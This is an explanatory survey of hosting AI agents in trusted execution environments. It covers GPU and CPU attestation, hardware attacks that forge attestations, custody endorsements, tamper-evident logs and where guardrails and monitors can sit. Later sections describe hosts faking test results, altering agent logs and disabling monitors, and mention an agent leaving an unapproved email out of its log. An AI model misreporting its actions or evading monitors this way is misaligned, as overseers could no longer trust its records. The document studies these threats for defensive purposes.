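A large language model needs a GPU, which has its own memory outside the processor's protection. Nvidia introduced a confidential computing mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation. The mode works only with a processor that has a feature such as TDX or SEV-SNP, and *C8s* (2026) describes the processor as the anchor of trust for the pair.

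Nvidia publishes few details of the mechanism, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by observing a running H100, a Hopper GPU. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from this secret and measurements of its firmware. It uses the attestation key to sign a report containing up to 64 measurements. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates back to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia service that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

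The GPU and the virtual machine also agree on a set of encryption keys, because the host can tap or tamper with the connection between them. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its controls. When Gu and colleagues scanned the control area from the host's side, 7.94 percent of the fields returned a value in ordinary mode and 0.02 percent in confidential mode. The researchers asked Nvidia to document what the 1,042 fields still readable in confidential mode do.

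Sources disagree on whether the GPU also encrypts its own memory. Patidar and colleagues and *C8s* say that it does, but Gu and colleagues report that the data is stored there unencrypted, behind the firewall. Gu and colleagues give the more detailed account and base it on an examination of the hardware.

Targon's virtual machine joins the two attestations by putting the GPU's report into the data field of its own TDX quote, so the processor's signature covers both. A verifier can confirm from this one package that a genuine Intel processor started the expected software and that the attached GPUs are genuine Nvidia models in confidential mode.

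### What the host can still do

A host that respects all these barriers still carries the agent's traffic. It can see when the agent communicates, how much, and with which addresses. This may reveal when the company is preparing a release. The host can also delay or drop messages, including a bug report or a stop command, and it can switch the machine off. Patidar et al. and Gu et al. both exclude shutdown from what their systems defend against.

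Some information also leaks inside the machine. Gu and colleagues found that the virtual machine encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but not most of the data that accompanies them. The host can track the commands' progress and may be able to reorder, repeat or omit some of them. How long a large transfer takes also gives a clue to its size. The researchers reported these findings to Nvidia.

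The whole design assumes that the chips' protection holds even though the host has full physical control of the machine. Patidar and colleagues state this assumption openly.

### What the protection costs

Two studies measured the performance overhead on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, by running language models with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a server with eight B200 GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, used an eight-GPU B300 server and a smaller machine.

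| GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, adapted software, ten request shapes | median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, adapted software, 2,048-token replies | 1.5% |
| B200 | The same on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| B200 | The same on eight GPUs, 256-token replies | 14% |
| B300 | gpt-oss-120B, limited request rate | 1% |
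| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 21% |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, one setting changed | 9% |
| B300 | Gemma-4-26B, default settings | 28% |

A trusted execution environment hardly slows the GPU itself. Yin and Wang found that the GPU multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The slowdown arises when the processor and the GPU communicate. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay for each command the processor sends to the GPU. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, and the extra delay lengthened the step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

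Serving software also normally saves time by copying finished tokens back while the GPU works on the next ones. In confidential mode, these copies have to queue, and trying to overlap them with the GPU's work slows serving further. Yin and Wang turned off this overlap for Qwen3.6-27B and recovered 57 percent of the lost speed. They also used a loader designed for confidential mode to cut the time to load gpt-oss-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds, which matters to a customer whose agent has to restart on a new machine.

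Most of the gap between 1 and 39 percent therefore comes from software, though the studies also used different models and GPUs. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main measurements five times, but most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs.

An agent that reads a long history and writes a short command at each step is one of the harder cases. With 256-token replies, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 9 percent to 14.5 percent as the input grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In that test, pairs of GPUs split the work of relating each token to earlier ones and had to encrypt the data they exchanged. When Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-397B without splitting this work, the loss fell from 11 percent to 2 percent over the same range. Training depends heavily on exchanges between GPUs. On eight B200s, it took 11 to 13 percent longer at 16-bit precision or with a tuned mixture-of-experts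 model.

Even a 28 percent loss of throughput, which raises the cost per token by about 38 percent, is small compared with the overhead of cryptographic proofs. However, cryptographic proofs don't require the customer to trust a chip maker.

### The unverified link between GPUs

The eight GPUs in a B300 server exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection that passes through switch chips. The host can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and rent each group to a different customer. A host program called the Fabric Manager sets up the groups and the routing tables that direct their traffic.

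Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify its virtual machine and its GPUs, and can see whether the link appears healthy. It cannot verify the Fabric Manager, its configuration or the routing tables, so it has to rely on the host to keep its traffic apart from other customers'. In their test, two customers with two GPUs each saw only their own GPUs. This shows that the separation works when the host sets it up properly, but not what a dishonest host could do. The GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic in this mode, and Yin and Wang report no breach.

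One suggestion is to run the Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can attest, and to sign the routing tables. A customer whose model fits on one GPU can avoid the problem by renting a GPU that isn't connected to others. Targon uses an older mode that assigns all the GPUs in a server to one virtual machine, so no other virtual machine shares the link.

### Code that passes and still fails

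A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is any good. For example, two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity audited parts of dstack in May and June 2025 and reported 14 findings. Phala, the company Yin and Wang work for, develops dstack to run ordinary applications in TDX virtual machines.

They rated one as high severity. The firmware dstack used comes in two versions, and Phala had built the one documented as trusting the hypervisor. TDX would have measured this firmware correctly, and a customer would have received a valid quote for software that wasn't designed to resist the host.

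Other findings concern software that the measurement left out. Dstack measured the file that lists which application packages to start, but not the packages themselves. If the list referred to a package by a changeable label such as "latest", anyone who controlled the store it came from could replace the package without changing the attestation. The accounting company's agent could then restart as a different program and still have a valid quote. Listing each package by its hash fixes this, and Phala agreed to require it for production use in its documentation. Dstack also left two configuration files unmeasured, and Phala documented why it considered measuring them unnecessary.

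In another case, the measurement changed but nobody compared it with the expected value. The key service in dstack's default test set-up gave an application its long-term keys even if the host had altered the application's start-up script, which could then have leaked them. A separate program for checking quotes did not test whether Intel had revoked a machine's certificate.

Dstack also let the host read applications' logs by default. If the accounting company's agent had written a password to its log, the host could have read the password without breaking any protection. Phala planned to turn this off in production versions. It fixed the firmware and the certificate check in code, and addressed several other findings in documentation. The audit describes the software as it was in mid-2025, not its current state.

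### From code to behaviour

Even sound software can change after launch. The maintenance agent may install new packages, or an attacker may exploit a bug in a running program. Targon's repeated attestations might not reveal either, because they confirm the measurement taken at launch. The registers change afterward only if software inside the virtual machine adds an entry.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to attest what a program does while it runs. The system records the path execution takes through the code on both the processor and the GPU, and compares it with a map of permitted paths. It also checks that the processor launches the right GPU program at each point. Without this check, an attacker could make a robot run a genuine model for another task instead of its obstacle detector, and each program's hash would still be correct. In a test, WarpGuard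 detected an attack that redirected a GPU program after launch, which a check at loading would have missed.

The WarpGuard prototype runs on a small computer for robots and similar devices, and its security depends on the operating system and drivers being trustworthy. On an ordinary machine, an untrusted host controls both, so WarpGuard does not yet solve the accounting company's problem.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to facts about models. Its software runs in a TDX virtual machine with an H100 and measures a task's inputs and outputs as well as the code. When a model answers a question, for example, the quote covers hashes of the model, the question, the reply and the conversation so far. A verifier who trusts the hardware can then confirm which model produced the reply without rerunning it. The software can also attest that a model was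 fine-tuned on particular data or that it scored a certain result on a particular test.

Most of the extra time goes into hashing the model. For a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B, the total time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. For a series of conversations totaling 50 questions, it rose by about the same amount, from 227 to 256 seconds, because the software could reuse the hash. Producing the signed evidence took about a second in either case.

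An attested test score is closer than a hash of the code to what a customer wants to know, but it covers only the questions in the test. A model with an excellent score may still misread a new bug report or follow a harmful instruction hidden in it. Tracing the program's execution wouldn't rule out these failures either, because a language model runs much the same code whether it writes a sound bug fix or a dangerous one.

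## Does the promise hold when the host owns the machine?

A customer can rely on an attestation only if nobody can extract the signing key from the processor. In September and October 2025, academic researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. They needed physical access to the machine, which a host that owns its hardware always has.

### What the attacks showed

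Within days of each other, an American team published an attack called WireTap and a European team published one called Battering RAM. The American team then extended its work to newer machines under the name TEE.fail.

| Attack | Team | Processors | Protection defeated | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Third-generation Intel Xeon | SGX | under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Intel and AMD servers with older memory (DDR4) | SGX and SEV | about $50 |
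| TEE.fail | Mainly Georgia Tech and Purdue | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | under $1,000 |

SGX is an older Intel feature that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that their attack mainly breaches confidentiality and that Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity.

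TEE.fail matters most for AI agents because it affects the features that protect whole virtual machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the highest trust level in Intel's scheme, so installing every available update would not have helped. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues say that a hobbyist can assemble theirs from second-hand parts.

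Anyone with an extracted key can sign an attestation for any software on any computer. The researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at the highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. A dishonest host could instead forge the measurement that the accounting company expects. The company would then release its weights, files and repository login to an unprotected machine.

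The forgery also undermines the GPU's attestation. Chuang and colleagues ran two applications built on Phala's dstack, one of them a chat interface for a language model, without any TEE protection. They still passed Nvidia's check by presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They could do this without breaking the GPU because the customer relies on the processor's quote to know which machine a GPU report belongs to, and the researchers could forge that quote.

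They also attacked two blockchain systems. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, uses TDX to stop its operators from exploiting customers' orders. The researchers showed on a test instance that an operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of customers without detection. Secret, a network for private contracts, gives all its validating machines the same master key. The researchers could obtain that key by attacking one machine, and then use it to get the whole network's confidential data.

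On AMD's Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, but they don't report obtaining the processor's own attestation key. On Milan, an older AMD generation, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret seed behind that key using software alone, so a host with a vulnerable Milan server needs no special equipment for this attack.

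### Why an update cannot fix it

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) can change how its current chips encrypt memory. The researchers trace the weakness to a trade-off between security and memory size. SGX on personal computers used stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. The server version supports up to a terabyte but lacks the earlier version's protection against altered or replayed memory contents. Current servers can stop the host's software from tampering with that memory, but they can't stop someone who has physical access to it.

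Chuang and colleagues call for research into encryption that works at this scale without the weakness. They expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### A danger the chip makers had excluded

Intel and AMD both consider these physical attacks out of scope, not failures of their products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on the day of the disclosure, Intel says the research does not change its position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same position as its reason for planning no countermeasures.

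Both companies had set this limit before the attacks. *Proof of Cloud* explains that they designed memory encryption to protect against a thief who removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere, but not against someone who attaches a device to a running server. They assumed the server would be in a data centre whose operator keeps such people out.

That assumption suits a bank that rents from a large cloud firm and mainly worries about the firm's administrators and other customers, but not a permissionless network, where the operator may be a stranger with a server at home. Chuang and colleagues write that such networks used TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. The networks often dismissed physical attacks as requiring a laboratory and expensive equipment.

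Manifold Labs had an economic reason to use strangers' machines. Its *Intel Whitepaper* says that the big clouds charge a premium for TEEs and offer few of them. The company's network, Targon, relies on TEEs to protect customers even from a host with full physical control, but TEE.fail showed that the Intel chips it attacked can't do this. NEAR AI, which sells a similar service, describes the host's operating system and the GPU's operator as "cryptographically locked out". That can be true of the host's software, but on vulnerable hardware it isn't true of an operator who can open the server.

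### How the networks responded

| Network | What the researchers demonstrated | What the network does now |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | Applications on dstack passed attestation without protection | Supports a registry of machines in known facilities; on Google Cloud, adds a second attestation signed by Google |
| Secret | One attacked machine exposed the network's master key | Admits machines on Microsoft's Azure automatically; others need approval or a vote |
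| Flashbots, for BuilderNet | An operator could steal secrets and trade ahead of customers | Already admitted only approved operators; now also checks whether a machine belongs to Google |
| Oasis | Not among the networks attacked | Joined Secret, NEAR and Nillion in an effort to verify where machines are |

The Ritual essay finds that every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation. The WireTap researchers had recommended such restrictions after they joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received its secret seed.

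Software that relies on someone else's verification can have the same problem. Automata's programs on 11 blockchains check Intel attestations for other projects, and its test version accepted a forged quote. The essay lists ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, among the projects exposed through Automata. Some of Automata's users add their own restrictions, such as lists of approved network addresses, so a forged quote alone may not give an attacker access.

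### A statement about who holds the machine

A standard attestation identifies the processor and the software but doesn't show whether the server is in a guarded data centre or somebody's garage. That information comes from a *custody endorsement*, a signed or witnessed statement of who physically holds the processor and how they protect it.

Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). The July 2026 draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies its format. Every TDX quote contains an identifier for the machine. The cloud provider signs a short file that pairs this identifier with the owner's name. When the accounting company receives a quote, it looks for a file with the same identifier and checks the provider's signature. If the provider sells the machine or suspects a stolen key, it can reset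 the processor, which creates a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer matches the machine.

Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these files, so any hosting firm can issue them, including a dishonest one. Bronk and colleagues state that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and customers have to decide which signers to accept. The format also has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement before it expires. Endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default, though the draft advises providers to keep lifetimes short.

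Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data centre operator could take an endorsed server out of the building and keep using its endorsement until it expires or the provider updates its records. Someone other than the owner may also have physical access to a machine from the start. If SPAN endorsed the computing units it plans to place at private homes, the endorsement would name the correct owner, but the household could still reach the hardware.

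*Proof of Cloud* proposes a stronger link between the agent and the building. Many servers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that records which software the machine started. The design uses it as a second witness:

1. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres.
2. When a server starts, it records measurements of its firmware and hypervisor in the TPM.
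3. The server creates a signing key that works only while these measurements match an approved state.
4. The protected virtual machine includes a hash of the matching public key in its own quote.
5. The customer checks both sets of evidence and confirms that they belong together.

The design is mainly meant to catch a host that runs the virtual machine at home but forwards questions about location to a genuine cloud server. The cloud server's key would not match the hash in the home machine's quote. If the host changed its software to hide the mismatch, it would lose access to the signing key. The researchers proved mathematically that the design prevents such relays and built a prototype on servers rented from Google.

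The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures and that the cloud provider doesn't tamper with its own machines. The design is also weaker if the provider runs the hypervisor and a software version of the TPM, because the customer then depends on the provider to run them honestly. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which can't record measurements after launch the way TDX can.

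A POE identifies the machine's owner but gives no information about the hypervisor, which a host can modify to spy on a protected virtual machine from outside. The TPM design also checks the hypervisor, but it requires more complicated software. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think a POE may be enough if the customer has a contract with a single cloud firm, and that the TPM design is more useful in permissionless networks.

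The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that shares its name with the paper, is building a public register that links processors to the facilities where they run. The hosting firm doesn't need to sign anything. zkVerify (2025), one of the alliance's members, says that several members check and sign each entry, so no single company can change the register. In the first half of 2026, the checks still depended on people visiting the machines, which the Ritual essay calls impractical for large numbers of processors. The alliance plans to add TPM evidence and continuous monitoring later.

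### What the large clouds attest

The three largest cloud firms differ in how they show a customer where a machine is.

| Cloud | Evidence of location | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS (Nitro) | Amazon signs the whole attestation | No encrypted memory of the TDX or SEV-SNP kind, so no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Azure | Microsoft certifies the key of a virtual TPM | The processor's quote measures Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's operating system |
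| Google Cloud | For TDX, Google lists its machines in a public register | The source code of the starting firmware is not public |

Google's register is new. The Ritual essay, written earlier in 2026, criticised Google for offering nothing like it for its ordinary protected virtual machines. A person could download Google's published firmware, run it on a TDX server in a basement and produce an attestation that appeared to come from Google.

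In the new check described in Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the customer takes the machine's identifier from the quote and looks it up in the register, which gives the machine's region and the date Google last renewed its certificates. Google also writes the identity of the customer's virtual machine into the quote, so a host can't substitute a quote from another virtual machine. A quote forged with a key from a home server would carry that server's identifier, which isn't in the register.

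Flashbots has added this check to its verification software but would prefer Intel's endorsements, because any hosting firm can adopt them. That matters for firms outside the three largest clouds. OVH and OpenMetal, for example, give customers direct access to TDX machines, but neither was signing statements of custody when the Ritual essay appeared.

None of these checks covers attacks that need only software. An administrator could carry out the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* without touching the server, so guards and cameras would not stop it. The host can also attack through firmware. In the BadAML attack described in the essay, the host supplied configuration data that gave it access to a protected virtual machine's memory. At the time, Google published no signed reference values for that data, so customers could not check it independently.

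### More hosts, more leaks

A customer who can't fully trust any host might use several. The Ritual essay argues that this strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. When several hosts run the same job, a single honest one can expose a false result by disagreeing, but if they all hold the same secret, any of them can leak it.

Suppose that each host independently has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest.

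| Hosts | At least one is dishonest | Most are dishonest | All are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% | 0.00003% |
| 9 | 37% | 0.003% | almost 0% |

Using nine hosts instead of one makes a false majority extremely unlikely, but it also makes the secret more than seven times as likely to reach a dishonest host. This danger to confidentiality was real for Secret Network, where every additional machine that held the master key was another place to steal it.

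The integrity argument has the same limits as replication in volunteer computing. A vote needs an honest majority, and runs of an agent on honest hosts may produce different results. The figures also assume hosts fail independently, but the hosts may all use processors with the same flaw. Nine Intel servers that all accept the same forged attestation don't provide nine independent checks. Hosts with different owners, in different countries and with different chips are less likely to fail together.

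For an agent, a leak can also destroy integrity. If the accounting company gives its repository login to nine hosts, any one of them can submit malicious code directly, without winning a vote. In TEE.fail, researchers similarly stole a secret key and then used it to forge evidence of integrity. Extra hosts help only if the company keeps the login away from them and compares their results itself before accepting code changes.

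It could also split the secret data among several hosts using *multi-party computation*, which lets them calculate with data that none of them can read alone. A leak then requires enough of them to cooperate. The essay recommends this method for networks that span several jurisdictions but warns that it adds delay, reduces throughput and creates much more network traffic. An AI agent already moves a great deal of data through a large model, so this overhead would be hard to accept.

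### When the law compels the operator

Encrypted memory offers some protection when a court or government agency orders an operator to hand over a customer's data. Dionna Glaze led much of Google's work on making its firmware verifiable before moving to Apple in 2025. The Ritual essay quotes her as saying the technology's purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She thinks it is a mistake to use TEEs to avoid having to trust the host.

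TEE.fail made the technical part of a physical attack cheap, but in a large data centre someone still has to bring in the equipment, pass the guards and work on a live server, and any of the staff involved might talk. The essay presents quieter methods as a greater concern. The operator controls the network, the hypervisor and the firmware updates, and a government could order it to change them without the customer's knowledge.

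According to the essay, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters are demands for customer and transaction records, and they usually forbid the recipient to disclose them. They don't cover the contents of a customer's files, for which US authorities need a warrant or another kind of order. The figure therefore shows that secret demands are routine, but it doesn't measure how often they expose the data inside a protected machine.

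The essay also suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep the root keys of the chips they sell. If so, a government could demand the keys from the chip maker and access to the encrypted data from the cloud firm. The author calls this speculative and gives no evidence that it has happened.

Choosing hosts in several countries doesn't solve the problem if each host can read everything, because a government then needs to compel only the host within its reach. The accounting company can learn from a custody endorsement which firm holds the machine, and therefore which country's courts can give that firm orders, but the endorsement can't prevent the firm from obeying them.

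### Does this only restore trust in large clouds?

A reader of the Ritual essay objected that it explains why nobody should trust TEEs and then recommends trusting a few cloud providers. The reader asked whether the essay meant that TEEs don't work and people should trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon instead.

The author replied that the attacks require physical access, and that an endorsement addresses this by showing that the machine is in a data centre and not in an attacker's hands. Intel's endorsements and the alliance's register could extend this assurance to many smaller firms, so customers would not have to rely on three American companies. The author conceded that legal compulsion remains a problem.

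The reply is convincing about what an endorsement adds to a TEE. A customer who trusts a provider to guard its building may not trust every administrator or every other customer on the same cluster. A working TEE would limit the damage if an intruder stole a key like the one SemiAnalysis found, which opened every machine in a provider's cluster. The accounting company would still have to trust the firm, but mainly to keep people away from the hardware.

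The objection remains strong for networks of strangers. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain from a physical attack. That reasoning is weaker for a small firm close to bankruptcy and hardly applies to an anonymous person with one server. Networks can still admit anyone who rents from an endorsed provider, as Secret does with Azure and Marlin's Oyster network does with AWS. But those people no longer supply the hardware, so the network gives up the idle machines it could have used.

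### Macs and open chips

Darkbloom, the network of privately owned Macs, tries to keep the promise without using a data centre. Eigen Labs, the company behind it, stores keys in a security chip in each Mac and uses Apple's device attestation to confirm that the computer is genuine and properly configured. It then relies on macOS to keep the owner from inspecting the running model.

This protection depends on software. Darkbloom does not use the hardware memory encryption that TDX and SEV-SNP provide, and the Ritual essay compares the protection's strength to that of a hardened Linux container. An owner who found a suitable flaw in macOS could bypass the protection. Eigen Labs also runs the central service that coordinates the network, and the source code is proprietary. TEE.fail did not test Macs, so it provides no evidence about how well they resist physical attacks. Customers have to trust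 Apple and Eigen Labs and assume that the Mac's owner can't break the operating system.

The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to make hardware that people could trust without relying on a chip maker or cloud provider. Its researchers plan to publish the chip designs and inspect finished chips without destroying them, so that outsiders can check whether a chip matches its design. They also want the chip to regenerate its signing key from tiny manufacturing variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations.

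If this works, a customer could send an agent to a stranger's machine without asking who guards it. But the initiative has not shown that it can resist a well-equipped owner. The essay's author changed its description of the key protection after a reader objected to the phrase "physically impossible". The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the complete processor still needs a feasibility study before anyone can start building it.

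## Can the customer trust the record of what the agent did?

A customer who wasn't watching an agent work has to reconstruct the sequence of model replies and actions from a log. The *harness*, the program that feeds text to the model and carries out its tool calls, usually writes that log. On a rented machine, the host controls the harness, so the party the customer may want to investigate also keeps the record.

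### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose the accounting company's agent runs on an ordinary machine without a TEE and reads a bug report about the software rounding tax incorrectly. It asks the model what to do, changes two lines of code, runs the tests, submits the fix to the repository and logs each step.

The report comes from the company's online issue tracker, and the host can alter it before it reaches the model. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host as the main adversary and uses a check called a *web proof*. The host and an independent notary must work together to operate the encrypted connection to the tracker, but only the host can read the content. The notary then signs a commitment to the exchange. The host can show the company all or part of the exchange, but it can't produce a valid proof for a report that the tracker never sent.

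Next the host sends the prompt to the model, and the host could add an instruction to it. If an outside provider runs the model, a second web proof covers the prompt and the reply, and the verifier also checks that the report in the prompt matches the one from the tracker. If the host runs the model itself, there is no outside server to base a web proof on, so the company needs a method of inference verification instead.

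A host that dislikes the model's decision can ask the model again until it gets a reply that suits it, then submit only that reply, with a genuine proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent this.

The model then asks for the tests, which the host can skip and report as passed. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, staged a similar deception. In 14 runs, they changed any failing test results to passing ones before the results reached the model or the log of its traffic. A separate record of the programs that ran on the machine exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, because it included each test program's exit code. But Dai and colleagues assume that the machine's operator is honest. A dishonest host could falsify the record of programs too, so the company still has to rerun the tests itself.

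When the agent submits the fix, the host can use the agent's login to submit different code. The repository is on another machine and keeps its own history, so the company can compare the submitted code with the model's verified reply. The history shows which account submitted the code, but not whether the agent or the host was using it.

Finally, the host can omit or invent log entries. The company can compare the log with the records of the tracker, the model provider and the repository, but none of those records covers the test run.

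Web proofs slow an agent down. A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds in Grigor and colleagues' tests. With a web proof, the first message took 2.5 seconds. The 32nd took 6.6 seconds, because an agent sends the whole conversation again at each step. Relaying the traffic through a TEE took only 2.0 seconds, but the customer then has to trust the TEE to keep the content secret. The researchers built a trading agent that uses the relay for public market data and web proofs for calls to the model, and it took 5.8 seconds to make a trading decision.

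The proofs are worthless if the notary helps the host or loses its signing key. They also aren't guaranteed to be recent, so a host can present an old one again. The host can also delay or withhold results.

### What a signed log proves

Many designs protect the log by chaining its entries. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later change breaks the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a chain that also uses a secret key. The researchers tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, such as changing, deleting or reordering entries, and repeated each 100 times. The check detected all 500 attempts, but the tamperer didn't have the key. A host that can read the key from memory can rewrite the whole log and recompute the chain.

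The hardware's owner can't change the log unnoticed if another party already holds a hash of it. *Right to History* (2026) logs agents' actions using a design that browsers rely on to detect wrongly issued website certificates. The log is a tree of hashes, and short proofs show that an entry is in it and that its keeper hasn't shown different versions to different people. The paper cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only a 3-kilobyte proof.

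Even then, the log shows only that nobody changed the entries after the other party received the hash. The entries may have been false or incomplete from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

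*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that better signatures cannot show an auditor whether an agent left an action out of its log. Suppose an agent's signed log lists two emails, both approved by a person. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log and its valid signatures would be the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Calling the claim "every email was approved" true would be wrong if there was a third email, and calling it false would be wrong if there wasn't, so the auditor can only call it undecidable.

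A record written by another system can help show whether the agent's log is complete. In Zhao and colleagues' constructed example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four. The mismatch doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person might have used the same account.

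For another email, the log contains a click on "approve" in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires a separate authorization server to issue a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment, but the server has no such permission. Zhao and colleagues count this as a violation, because an approval recorded only by the agent's own software is not independent evidence.

If the server's records are complete, one email without a permission refutes the firm's claim, but the auditor needs evidence covering every email to support it. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. A dishonest host can do both, so the accounting company can't treat a log entry as proof that the agent acted.

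Logs can be misleading even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply without logging the reply or the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. They also had an AI model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

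Reading a record carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place each, an AI reader noticed 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the untouched records. Human readers noticed 37 percent and wrongly suspected 10 percent. Comparing each record with a second log, kept outside the harness, worked far better. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The tasks were limited to seven minutes.

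The machine's operator kept that second log, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest host. The model provider's copies of the calls do, because the host can't change them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the second log exactly. But the provider can't detect a faked test result, because it arrives as part of the next prompt. And if the host runs an open model itself, there is no separate provider to keep copies.

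### Why repeating an action is a poor check

Volunteer-computing projects can give the same job to several hosts because an extra result does no harm. If agents on three hosts each send a client the same invoice reminder, the client receives three emails. If each makes the same $500 payment, the company pays $1,500. The first run can also change what the second has to work on. Once one agent's bug fix is in the repository, the next agent has nothing to fix.

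Hosts can instead compare their proposed actions before anyone carries one out. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, sketches a scheme in which several servers run the agent, agree on a transaction, and sign it jointly with a key split among them. No server holds the whole key, so a dishonest server can't make a payment alone.

But the servers can only sign if they agree, and honest runs may word an email or fix a bug differently. Grigor and colleagues add that this kind of re-execution needs deterministic programs, while agents often read fast-changing data, such as prices. They also consider it too expensive for large models. The scheme may suit a payment with a fixed amount and recipient, but it is a poor fit for the maintenance agent.

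### Where a monitor can sit

A log helps the company after the agent has acted, while a monitor checks actions as they happen and can block them. The monitor is reliable only if the host can't interfere with it.

| Where the monitor runs | What it can see | What a dishonest host can do |
|---|---|---|
| On the host's system | Files, programs and network traffic | Change it, switch it off or invent its reports |
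| In a TEE beside the agent | Prompts, replies and tool calls | Cut its connection, or break the TEE |
| At the service the agent calls | Requests that reach that service | Send requests that look like the agent's |

The company can use a monitor at the repository without trusting the host or the host's processor. The monitor can block a change to the payment code until someone at the company approves it. But it can't observe the steps before the request, and it won't detect the host copying the company's files or using another service.

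### Guardrails inside a TEE

A *guardrail* is a filter that checks an agent's messages or tool calls. People who run an agent may falsely claim to use one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for outsiders to verify this claim. A TEE loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail, and the developer's private agent then runs under that program's control. Each reply comes with an attestation that covers the program's code and hashes of the input and the reply.

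In 210 attempts, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation, or the reply itself. Verification failed every time, as it should if the hashes and signatures work properly. The protection made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25 to 38 percent slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary server, mainly because this type of TEE needs a lot of memory.

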